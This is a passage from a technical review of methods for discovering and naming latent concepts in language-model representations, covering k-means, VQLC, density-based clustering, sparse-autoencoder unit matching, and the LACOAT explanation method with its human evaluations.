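The test may have favoured k-means, which works best on round clusters. Training a model to predict tags pulls words with the same tag together, which could make the clusters rounder than those in an ordinary language model. Still, k-means has become common, and *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to every layer of models trained on program code.

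### Clusters that are not round

K-means works best when clusters are roughly round and similar in size, because it draws the boundary halfway between two centres regardless of how far each cluster spreads. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new words to the BERT cluster with the nearest mean, many ended up in the wrong cluster, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular shapes.

Shafran and colleagues start from k-means centres, then fit a stretched bell curve (a Gaussian) to each region and assign vectors by probability instead of distance. Suppose region A is elongated and centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B is round and centred at (6, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The point (3.5, 0) is nearer to B's centre, so k-means would put it in B. But if both regions are equally common, the point has about an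 80% probability of belonging to A, because it is less than one standard deviation from A's centre and 2.5 standard deviations from B's.

Unequal cluster sizes cause a different problem, which Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) studied in speech in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*. They cut recordings into words, computed a vector for each with a speech model, and ran several clustering algorithms, each set to produce as many clusters as there were different words. In natural language a few words are very frequent and most are rare, yet k-means produced clusters of nearly equal size. It rarely put different-sounding words together, but it scattered the occurrences of frequent words over many clusters. On a score out of 100 for keeping occurrences of the same word together, k-means reached 26 and average linkage 53.

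Slabbert and colleagues point out that Ward's criterion shares some of this bias because it also minimises the spread around a mean. Whether agglomerative clustering makes assumptions about shape depends on the merging rule, although *To Word Senses and Beyond* describes it as free of them. In work on text, the cap on occurrences per word probably reduces the problem, since it removes much of the difference in frequency before clustering.

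### Learning a codebook

In VQLC, the K vectors of the codebook, called codes, serve as cluster centres. Training keeps the language model frozen and applies the following steps to each batch of its representations.

The encoder turns a representation h into a vector z of the same length:

z = LN(Wh + b + r(h)).

Here Wh + b is a linear function of h, r(h) is a small nonlinear correction, and LN (layer normalization) rescales the result. Because the correction is small, z can stay close to the original representation while the encoder shifts it to make it easier to describe with a limited number of codes.

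The quantizer then replaces z with the nearest code e, measured by squared distance. Before training, Yu and colleagues choose initial codes that are spread out. They first pick the encoded vector farthest from the average, then repeatedly add the vector farthest from its nearest already chosen code.

Next, each code moves a little towards the vectors assigned to it. For every code, the method keeps a running count n and a running sum m:

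n ← 0.99n + 0.01 × (number of vectors assigned in this batch)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01 × (sum of those vectors)

The new code is m/n. Suppose the vectors are one-dimensional, with n = 10 and m = 20, so the code is at 2. If a batch has ten vectors assigned to this code, with an average of 3, then n stays at 10, m becomes 19.8 + 0.3 = 20.1, and the code moves to 2.01. Each batch therefore moves the code only slightly, which keeps training stable.

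If a batch assigns no vectors to a code, n and m both shrink by 1% and the code doesn't move. A code in an empty part of the space could therefore stay there throughout training. To prevent this, the method moves a code that has gone 100 steps without an assignment to one of the vectors in the current batch that lie farthest from their own codes. It moves at most two codes this way per step.

Finally, a decoder tries to rebuild the original representation from the code alone. If ĥ is its attempt, the loss is

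L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25‖z − e‖².

The first term rewards codes that preserve information about h, and the second keeps z close to its code. Without the first term, the encoder could map every representation to a single point and make the second term 0. Choosing the nearest code is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training copies the decoder's gradient to the encoder, as if the quantizer had left z unchanged. Gradient descent updates only the encoder and decoder, because the running averages already update the codes.

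After training, Yu and colleagues freeze everything and run the training data through once more. The tokens assigned to a code form a concept, and the average of their encoded vectors becomes the concept's vector. They use this average instead of the code because the code is still influenced by earlier stages of training.

Without the encoder and decoder, VQLC would be a form of k-means that updates its centres batch by batch. VQLC still assigns each vector to the nearest centre, so its advantage over k-means has to come from the encoder, which can reshape the space so that this rule works better. When Yu and colleagues removed concepts from representations to see how predictions changed, VQLC did about as well overall as the two clustering methods, with its clearest gains on Llama and Qwen.

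### The scaling test

Yu and colleagues compared the computing resources that the three methods needed on film reviews, using between 10,000 and 500,000 representations from a Qwen model, each consisting of 2,048 numbers. The table gives the largest run that each method completed.

| Method | Tokens | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (LACOAT) | 200,000 | 229 GB | about 3.5 hours at 100,000 tokens |
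| K-means | 500,000 | 17.5 GB | about 7 minutes |
| VQLC | 500,000 | 2.5 GB | about 9 minutes |

Hierarchical clustering failed on larger sets, as expected, since 500,000 tokens have 125 billion pairwise distances, which would take up about 1,000 GB. VQLC's memory use grew only from 1.9 GB at 10,000 tokens to 2.5 GB, because it processes one batch at a time and its codebook has a fixed size.

The figures are not fully comparable because they measure GPU memory for k-means and VQLC but RAM for LACOAT. The gap between k-means and VQLC is also partly due to the implementation, since k-means can work in batches too. *SemiAdapt-Instruct* used such a version, with 4,096 vectors at a time, to search for K. The quality of VQLC's concepts is therefore a stronger reason than memory to choose it over k-means.

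### Concepts that connect two layers

All of these methods analyze one layer at a time. In a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and Llama, each layer adds its result to a running total, so much of what one layer contains turns up again in the next. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLVQ-VAE, a method meant to find codes that capture what matters between two layers. It encodes a representation from a lower layer, replaces it with a code, and trains the decoder to predict the representation at a higher layer from that code. For BERT, the paper uses layers 8 and 12.

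The codes start from k-means centres. During training, the method assigns each vector to one of its five nearest codes, drawn at random with a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the vector and the code. If the squared distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it picks the nearest code 64% of the time and the second nearest 23% of the time. Rarely used codes can therefore still receive vectors, so fewer of them end up unused.

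The decoder is a six-layer transformer that receives the codes for a whole sentence. It can also use the encoder's output before quantization. Garg and colleagues added this connection to carry fine detail, so that the codes could represent broader concepts. But with this connection, an accurate prediction of the higher layer no longer proves that the codes contain the necessary information.

One experiment tested what the second layer contributes by comparing CLVQ-VAE with a version that used only one. It removed the concept assigned to each sentence's most important word from the sentence's representation and measured how far the accuracy of a separately trained classifier fell. The two-layer version caused the larger fall in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, though in three of those nine the difference was less than half a percentage point. The largest difference was on toxic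 comments with RoBERTa, where accuracy fell by 33% with two layers and 1% with one. Ordinary clustering did even better there, at 38%. A second layer can help a great deal, but the results don't show when it will.

### Leaving tokens unassigned

The methods described so far assign each token to at least one cluster. Density-based clustering looks for crowded areas of the space and can leave the tokens between them unassigned. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) applied it to nine language models, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama and Qwen with up to 32 billion parameters. Their method, NLMCD (non-linear multi-dimensional concept discovery), comes from research on image models.

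They collected 100,000 tokens from 5,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded their representations at every layer. Distances between points in thousands of dimensions tend to be similar, which makes crowded areas hard to find, so they first reduced each representation to 50 numbers with UMAP. This algorithm is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, 30 in this case, and preserves large distances less faithfully.

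A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, then finds clusters without requiring the user to choose K. It measures how crowded the area around a point is by the distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour, connects points in crowded areas, and keeps groups of at least 50. Across all layers, the method found 9,398 concepts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 11,496 in a Qwen model of the same size, or roughly 300 per layer. The minimum group size still limits the number of clusters, since 100,000 tokens can form at most 2,000 groups of 50.

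Coverage is the share of tokens that end up in a cluster. Its median was about 45%, and it fell from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones. Specht and colleagues attribute the fall to the richer, more complex content of later layers. They also note that coverage in image models is typically only about 20%. However, the language clusters were less clearly separated than those in image models. Their median separation score was 0.27, compared with about 0.5 for image models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

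A token can go unassigned even if the network represents it well. A concept that occurs 40 times in the sample cannot form a cluster of 50, and HDBSCAN's computational demands make it hard to use a much larger sample. Specht and colleagues also set the algorithm to prefer the smallest dense groups, which leaves more of the points between them unassigned than the alternative setting would. They used the same settings at every layer, taken from the work on images, and other settings would give other percentages. UMAP adds some uncertainty because the clusters exist in its 50-dimensional version of the space, which can exaggerate gaps.

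Representations can also contain information that doesn't form clusters. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* makes this point about emotions, so it also trains linear classifiers on the vectors it clusters. A property that varies smoothly along a direction, for example, leaves no gap for a clustering algorithm to find, but a linear classifier can easily detect it.

Even so, HDBSCAN's coverage shows how many tokens lie in no dense group, which the other methods don't reveal. At a layer where HDBSCAN covers 40% of the 100,000 tokens, k-means would assign all of them to clusters, including the 60,000 outside any dense group. Explanations could flag such tokens by reporting how far each lies from its cluster's centre, compared with the cluster's other members. VQLC already computes such distances during training to revive dead codes.

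Researchers can also test how well clusters alone reproduce a network's predictions. Liu and Arık (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*. They clustered the representations at several layers, gave each image a probability of belonging to each cluster, and predicted its class from the classes of the training images in those clusters. On new images, this method reproduced 92% of the network's predictions for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 61% for CIFAR-100 with its labels grouped into 20 broad classes.

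## Matching clusters to human names

A clustering algorithm returns each cluster as an unnamed list of members. To name a cluster, researchers can compare it with existing labels, such as parts of speech, or have a person or a language model describe what its members have in common.

### The alignment rule

Dalvi and colleagues tagged the words in their data with existing linguistic categories, and labeled a cluster with a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to it. Suppose 46 of the 50 words in a cluster (92%) are plural nouns. The cluster would be labeled "plural nouns". It would not get that label at the 95% threshold that Hawasly and colleagues used, which would require 48 plural nouns. If the other four words are singular nouns, the broader label "noun" covers all 50 words and passes both thresholds. Match rates therefore depend on the threshold and on how specific the labels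 are.

The matches also depend on the tagger. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applied the 90% threshold to seven models, using a part-of-speech tagger that was 96.7% accurate. If a tagger with that accuracy made errors at random, a cluster of 50 true plural nouns would miss the 95% threshold about 23% of the time, but the 90% threshold less than 1% of the time.

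Very small clusters match human labels too easily. Two random words often share a part of speech, while 45 out of 50 random words almost never do. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster with only "good" and "great", which matches "adjective" perfectly. Splitting the data into many tiny clusters would therefore raise the match rate without making the clusters more meaningful.

The rule depends only on what share of the cluster's words have the label, not on what share of the label's words are in the cluster. If the data contain 5,000 plural nouns, the cluster above holds fewer than 1% of them, and dozens of other clusters could have the same name.

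### How many clusters match linguistic categories

Of the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. No other type of category matched more than 10% of them. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, the share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose to 50%.

Sajjad and colleagues counted a cluster as matched if it fitted any of their categories, and averaged the results over all layers. The last column of the table shows the effect of merging fine grammatical and semantic tags into broader ones.

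| Model | Clusters matched | With broader tags |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% |
| BERT, multilingual | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4% | 81.0% |

A high match rate doesn't mean a model is better or easier to understand. XLNet outperformed BERT on standard language tasks but matched fewer categories. The multilingual models split words into smaller pieces, so many of their clusters matched only because the words shared a string of letters. A label can also be correct but too general, such as "capitalised words" for a list of footballers. More than 98% of the clusters that matched a capitalisation pattern consisted of names.

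Besides spelling-based clusters, the lowest layers contained many that matched WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. These matches declined in higher layers, while grammatical categories were most common around layers 8 to 10 of 12. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to context, since WordNet's labels and the representations at the very start of the network don't depend on the surrounding sentence, but the part of speech of a word like "run" does. No category dominated the last layers.

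Many unmatched clusters combined several categories. One contained country names and their adjectives, and another contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with related meanings. In cased BERT, 13% of clusters matched a single part of speech, and another 25% matched a combination of two or three. Longer combinations fit more clusters but are less informative, since a label listing every part of speech would fit them all.

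Other unmatched clusters made sense but had no label in the catalogue. Dalvi and colleagues had three people examine 279 of BERT's last-layer clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. The three judged 243 of the clusters, or 87%, to be meaningful, and needed 174 labels for them, 152 of which concerned meaning. One cluster combined female family roles such as "Granny" with jobs such as "housekeeper" and "maid". A part-of-speech tag would have hidden this association, which matters to anyone checking the model for bias.

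The 87% may be too high, because people are good at finding something in common between words they see together. Mixing in randomly assembled groups would show how often this happens. The annotators' agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed about whether a cluster was meaningful.

### Names written by language models

Reading thousands of clusters takes people a long time, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Specht and colleagues used Mistral-Small-24B to name the clusters they had found with NLMCD, their density-based method. For each cluster, the prompt listed up to 20 of its most frequent tokens, four passages that each ended at one of the tokens, and the ten next tokens that the network under study predicted most often. The researchers asked for a label of two to six words and warned against vague ones such as "abbreviations".

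The naming prompt also included the depth of the layer, which could influence the answer. Specht and colleagues therefore sorted the clusters into types with a separate prompt that left out the names, the network and the layer. The table shows the results over all layers.

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.7% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 53.2% | 7.0% |

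The prompt used a broad definition of "syntactic" that included punctuation, formatting, word pieces and position in the sentence. The syntactic share stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two-thirds of Qwen's, then fell as mixed clusters became more common. These percentages count clusters, so a rare topic with 50 tokens has the same weight as a punctuation mark with thousands. They also rely on the judgment of one language model.

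Specht and colleagues call the names hypotheses for inspection. Their comparison of clusters between two versions of a Llama-based model, taken from successive stages of training, shows why inspection is needed. One of the closest matches paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". The namer may have described similar clusters in unrelated ways. Or the matching score may overstate their similarity, because it compares pairs of tokens, and two small clusters agree on nearly all pairs when most tokens belong to neither.

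A name can also be accurate but fit neighbouring clusters equally well. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) addresses this by presenting 64 clusters in one prompt, sorted into 12 groups, and asking for names that contrast with each other. The prompt gives the most weight to prototypical members. This should produce clear names, but they may not fit members near a cluster's edge.

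A language model can write a fluent description of a list even when the items have no common property. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT5-mini describe 36,864 units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), based on the 16 contexts that activated each unit most strongly. The model described one unit as capturing "short, standalone identifier-like tokens". The examples included the file extension "yml", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The description is vague enough to cover this mixture. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had prompted the model for the unit's meaning without giving it the option to answer that there was none.

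*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a second language model may not catch such errors, since it may find the name coherent when shown the same evidence. The paper, which presents a library of over 33,000 concepts, therefore proposes two tests. The evidence for a concept must have a recoverable structure, and the label must name that structure at least as well as labels that people write independently. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* reports that language models' labels for 500 clusters from models of program code were often more consistent and expressive than human ones, but consistent labels can still be wrong.

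A stricter check uses members that the namer has not seen. Researchers set aside part of the cluster, mix it with other words, and ask a judge to pick out the members using only the name. The result depends on how many other words there are. If a judge accepts 90% of members and 5% of non-members, about 95% of the accepted words are members in a test with equal numbers of both. But if the cluster contains only 2% of the vocabulary and the same judge goes through all of it, the judge would correctly accept 1.8% of the vocabulary and wrongly accept 4.9%, so only about 27% of the accepted words would be members.

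Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a gap of this kind in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A rule describing an SAE unit associated with the letter b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

### Why one name per unit is not enough

Even an accurate name can mislead if the reader assumes the unit contains the whole concept and nothing else. SAEs are useful for studying this because each unit is active for some inputs and zero for the rest. The inputs that activate a unit form a set, like a cluster, but the sets overlap because one input can activate many units.

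Zhang and colleagues also define a concept as a set of examples, so naming a unit means comparing two sets. Precision is the share of a unit's inputs that have the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's examples that activate the unit. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low. The cluster with 46 plural nouns has a precision of 0.92 but a recall of 46/5,000 = 0.009, so its F1 is 0.02.

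The paper distinguishes three degrees of success. Units detect a concept if they are all active on every example of it. They separate it if, in addition, each other input in the data leaves at least one of them inactive. They approximate it if the region where they are all active also fits the concept closely in parts of the space that contain no data, which matters for unfamiliar inputs.

The square of four animals shows why separating a concept may take several units. Tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Let one unit be active where h₁ − h₂ < 1 and another where h₂ − h₁ < 1. The first covers tigers, zebras and cows, and the second covers tigers, zebras and lions. With one example of each animal, either unit alone identifies the striped animals with a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Only the striped animals activate both units,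 so requiring both to be active gives an F1 of 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a combination of SAE units with flat boundaries can separate a concept if and only if no other data point lies inside, or arbitrarily close to, the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples. A lion at the centre of the square would lie directly between the tigers and the zebras, so no number of these units could separate the striped animals from the lion.

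In trained SAEs, combining units often helped. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one unit to 0.887 with seven. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, it rose from 0.446 with one unit to 0.768 with five. The gain was smaller for one-star reviews, from 0.541 with one unit to 0.590 with three. In SAEs with flat boundaries, 13 of 15 real concepts got their best score from several units. In Top-K SAEs, only the most active units stay on, which can give a single unit a more complicated region. When the comparison included both designs, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K unit. One-to-one matching can therefore work, but it needs testing for each SAE and concept.

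Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using tokens grouped by their first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these units matched their letter closely. The unit for b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so a better name would be something like "b near the start". A person who checked only words beginning with b would miss this.

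### Building a concept from several units

The units in the animal example were too broad, and requiring both to be active narrowed them down. An SAE can also split a concept into units that are too narrow, in which case the concept is present when any of them is active. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit for this case. The procedure selects the unit that best matches the human labels, sets aside the examples that this unit covers, and repeats this with the rest. It stops when another unit no longer improves F1, or when it reaches a set maximum.

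Suppose photos 1 to 6 show a striped bird. Unit A is active on photos 1 to 4, unit B on 4 to 7, and unit C on 1 to 3. Their F1 scores are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.67. Picking the two units with the highest scores would give A and C, but A already covers every photo C does, so F1 would stay at 0.80. The matching procedure starts with A, then adds B because it covers photos 5 and 6, which A misses. Together, A and B cover all six photos of striped birds and one other photo, which gives an F1 of 0.92.

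Klotz and colleagues tested the procedure on SAEs trained on the representations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The human labels covered 312 visible attributes of birds and 80 kinds of everyday object. An SAE with more units will match more labels by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Combinations of up to three units generally beat single units. With up to ten units, one SAE trained on the everyday scenes scored 0.34 with 256 units and 0.40 with 2,048. Taking the ten best individual matches instead gave 0.08 and 0.16. When they allowed up to 20 units per bird attribute, half of the attributes needed no more than five.

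A unit can match a concept well only because it responds to something that accompanies the concept. In one SAE, the unit matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird photos that differed in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differed in one object. They then checked whether the matched units switched on when the attribute or object appeared and off when it disappeared. Trained SAEs passed this test far more often than untrained ones, which scored near zero. But for Top-K SAEs of CLIP's bird representations, matching scores rose as the SAE grew to 2,048 units, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The SAE that best matched human labels therefore responded less reliably to the concepts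 than a smaller one did.

The human labels limit these scores too. For the label "orange upperparts", the matched units responded to only orange birds, but three of the four strongest examples lacked the label because their orange was on the underside. "Orange" would have been a better name, but it was not on the list.

When a method assigns each representation to exactly one fixed cluster, researchers can merge several clusters under one name to cover a concept that the algorithm has split. They can't narrow a mixed cluster by intersecting it with another, because the two have no members in common. Instead, they have to divide the mixed cluster further or give it a name that reflects the mixture.

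## Explaining one prediction with clusters fixed in advance

Once the clusters are fixed, LACOAT explains a prediction by selecting the input's most important tokens, assigning their representations to clusters, and having a language model describe what the input and the cluster have in common. Yu and colleagues tested it on BERT, the related models RoBERTa and XLM-R, and the larger Llama 2.

### Scoring the tokens

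Suppose a classifier labels the review "A warm, funny film that never drags" as positive. To find which tokens led to that label, LACOAT uses an attribution method called integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to correct a weakness of ordinary gradients, which can be 0 even for an input that matters. Its example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so ordinary gradients would attribute none of the output of 1 to x.

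Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′, an input that carries no information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

F is the model's output (such as the probability of "positive"), x_i is one of the numbers in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Adding the scores of all the numbers in a token's vector gives one score for the token.

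LACOAT uses a vector of zeros as the baseline and computes the gradient at 500 points on the path. It then keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for at least half of the total attribution. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.94 for the review and 0.40 for the baseline, a difference of 0.54 to divide among the words. If "funny" gets 0.20, "warm" 0.15, "never" 0.09, "drags" 0.04 and the other three words 0.06 in total, LACOAT keeps only "funny" and "warm", because their combined 0.35 is more than half. The explanation omits "never drags", although that phrase also praises the film.

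The scores depend on the choice of baseline. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), the model should give the baseline a score near 0. A zero vector may not meet this condition in a two-class task. In the example, the scores account for the rise from 0.40 to 0.94 but not for the first 0.40.

Attribution methods can also divide credit differently when a prediction depends on two inputs together. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from baseline to input. A method that adds the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results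 somewhat subjective. LACOAT works with any attribution method, but changing the method may change which tokens are kept and therefore which clusters the reader sees.

### From words to whole sentences

LACOAT can explain a prediction at any layer. For one negative review, Yu and colleagues looked up the cluster of the most important token at three layers of RoBERTa. At layer 0, the cluster contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6, it contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the last layer, it contained whole sentences similar to the review. They found the last layer's clusters the most informative and based most of their evaluation on them.

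When a BERT-type model classifies a sentence, only the special sentence token's last-layer vector affects the label, so that token receives all the attribution in that layer.

This affects how to interpret one check on LACOAT, which measured how often the most important token belonged to a cluster dominated by the predicted class. In the last layer, it did for more than 99% of film reviews with BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, and for 71% with Llama 2. Any sensible attribution method would have selected the same token in the BERT-type models, so their result mainly shows how well the clusters separate the two classes, although the researchers took it as confirmation that the attribution step works.

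### Assigning a representation to a cluster

Since the nearest cluster mean is often the wrong cluster, LACOAT trains a logistic regression classifier on the clustered representations, with their cluster numbers as labels. The classifier learns a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each cluster, and gives cluster k the probability

p_k = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j),

where the sum runs over all K clusters. It then picks the cluster with the highest probability. The boundaries between clusters are flat, as with nearest means, but they need not lie halfway between the centres.

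To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on 90% of the clustered representations and had it assign the other 10% to clusters. An assignment counted as correct if it matched the original clustering. The table gives the results for the last layer.

| Task and model | Right cluster ranked first | Right cluster in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, BERT | 84% | 99% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 68% | 94% |
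| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 71% | 96% |
| Sentiment, XLM-R | 55% | 92% |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 | 66% | 95% |

The classifier was right almost every time in BERT's first layers. The task is easy there because a word's vector still depends mostly on the word itself, and the training data usually contain other occurrences of the same word. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy in later layers to crowding, as both the representations and the clusters lie closer together. The top-five results fit this explanation, since the right cluster was usually among the close alternatives.

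Even so, LACOAT would show the wrong cluster for about a third of BERT's sentiment representations. The rate could be higher for new reviews, because the representations in the test were also used to form the clusters. A mistake matters little if the wrong cluster is nearly the same as the right one, but accuracy alone doesn't show how often it is. Showing the two or three most probable clusters would show the uncertainty. For BERT's sentiment representations, the top two included the right one 83% of the time.

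### Describing the cluster in words

A last-layer cluster can contain hundreds of sentences, so Yu and colleagues show the reader five at random. Such a small sample can make a cluster look more uniform than it is. If 70% of a cluster's sentences are positive, five random ones will all have the same sentiment about 17% of the time.

They also gave the input and the sample to ChatGPT and asked for the most prominent relation between them. For one positive review, ChatGPT identified praise for different aspects of a film and its actors.

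The researchers left the predicted label out of the prompt because, when they included it, ChatGPT connected the input, the cluster and the label whether or not the label was correct. Explaining a wrong prediction is legitimate, since the classifier did make it. But ChatGPT had no information about the classifier's computation beyond the cluster, so it could only produce a reason that fitted the label, and it might have justified the opposite label just as fluently. Leaving out the label prevents this, but the text then describes only the cluster and not why the cluster would lead to the prediction.

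In one example, BERT labelled a negative review as positive. The review's cluster was a useful warning about this prediction because it mixed praise such as "manages to charm" with complaints such as "never quite lives up to its promise", and ChatGPT found no clear relation between the sentences. When the researchers replaced "laughing" with "kidding", the prediction became correct and the review moved to another cluster, which ChatGPT described as negative opinions and criticisms.

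The generated text can also hide such a warning. In another example, a model wrongly tagged the adjective "deputy" as a noun. The cluster contained both nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the model had not separated the two, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns.

### Did the explanations help people?

Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions, 28 of them correct and 22 wrong. The table shows how many explanations met each criterion after the researchers combined the annotators' answers.

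| Criterion | Correct predictions (28) | Wrong predictions (22) | All (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input and the cluster were related | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| The cluster helped in understanding the prediction | 27 | 17 | 44 |
| The generated text helped | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| The text described the cluster accurately | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| The text was relevant to the task | 17 | 6 | 23 |

The clusters did much better than the text. No cluster hindered understanding, while the text hindered it in four cases and made no difference in 29 others. The text helped with only one of the wrong predictions, where a reader would most want an explanation. In most of those cases, ChatGPT found no relation between the input and the cluster. Yu and colleagues think a better prompt might get ChatGPT to describe the problem instead.

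These judgments are evidence of plausibility. The annotators reported whether an explanation helped them understand, but they did not have to use it, for instance to predict how the model would classify another review. Their agreement on whether the cluster helped was modest, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure may be too high, because it compares each annotator's answer with a combined answer that the annotator helped determine.

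In a second study, four annotators rated the usefulness of LACOAT, integrated gradients and another concept-based method, Cockatiel, from 1 to 3 on 100 inputs, with ties allowed. Depending on the annotator, LACOAT scored at least as high as both alternatives on 72–87% of inputs. Because ties counted in its favour, LACOAT would have met this criterion 52% of the time if the scores had been random. Its advantage is therefore real but smaller than the percentages suggest. Some of it may also come from showing more material, since the annotators saw LACOAT's clusters from three layers but only one layer for each of the other methods.

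In a later, harder test, Garg and colleagues showed 14 annotators word clouds of clusters for film reviews, without the reviews or the predictions, and asked them to guess whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative". The annotators were right 54% of the time with LACOAT's clustering method and 78% with CLVQ-VAE, which learns its clusters from two layers. With 133 guesses per method, 54% is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

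However, the LACOAT clusters in this test came from an intermediate layer, where far fewer clusters contain only one class than in the last layer. People might have guessed the model's predictions much better with last-layer clusters, but a cluster of positive reviews can show what the model predicted without explaining why.

### When an explanation restates the answer

In BERT's last layer, 78% of the clusters were class-pure, meaning that at least 90% of their tokens came from reviews of one class. The share was 95% for RoBERTa, 94% for XLM-R and 67% for Llama 2. These figures understate the problem for sentence classification because they include clusters of words. In the check on attribution, more than 99% of the sentence tokens in the BERT-type models' training data belonged to a class-pure cluster with the same label as the prediction.

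The explanation for the "never drags" review would therefore very likely be a set of other positive reviews. In other words, the model classified this review as positive because it represented the review like others labeled positive. This is accurate but nearly circular, since the last layer's task is to separate positive reviews from negative ones.

The separation develops over the layers. Only 50 of BERT's 400 clusters were class-pure at layer 0, compared with 311 in the last layer. In RoBERTa, the number rose from 141 to 352 between layers 8 and 9. Clusters from earlier layers are therefore less likely to just match the predicted class, but the network processes those layers' representations further before it makes a prediction.

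A word's code can also reflect the class of its review. The codebook that Garg and colleagues trained on film reviews assigned the word "entertainment" to a code dominated by negative reviews in one review and to one dominated by positive reviews in another. A reader who sees only the code's members may therefore learn more about the positive or negative verdict than about the word itself.

A class-pure cluster can still be more informative than the label. BERT had 81 positive clusters, and one that contains praise for actors is more specific than the word "positive". But this detail explains the prediction only if it influenced the prediction. A simple control would compare each cluster with five random reviews from the predicted class. If annotators found the random reviews equally helpful, the cluster would add little beyond the label. The study compared LACOAT with other explanation methods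 but did not include this control.

Yu and colleagues regard class-pure clusters as evidence that the models have organised their latent space around the task, and several of their examples provide information beyond the label. RoBERTa classified a harmless sentence with religious and cultural terms as toxic. Its cluster contained many insults, and ChatGPT found that the sentence and the cluster shared a religious and cultural context. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity, which would be useful to know in an audit. In another case, the cluster drew attention to a critical review that was mislabelled "positive". Clusters can also show differences between models. For one input that both models classified correctly, XLM-R's cluster was a large group of words, many of them about finance, while RoBERTa's was smaller and contained mostly units of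 measurement.

### Tasks that combine several sentences

LACOAT is less informative when a prediction depends on how two sentences relate. Yu and colleagues tested it on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the last layer, 82% of RoBERTa's clusters and 58% of XLM-R's were class-pure, but none of BERT's were.

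BERT classified 84.0% of the sentence pairs correctly, almost the same as XLM-R's 84.5%, so it must have represented the classes in a way that clustering did not recover. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that BERT may not have captured the task. Clustering groups vectors by their overall distance, so differences in topic could outweigh a smaller difference that the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

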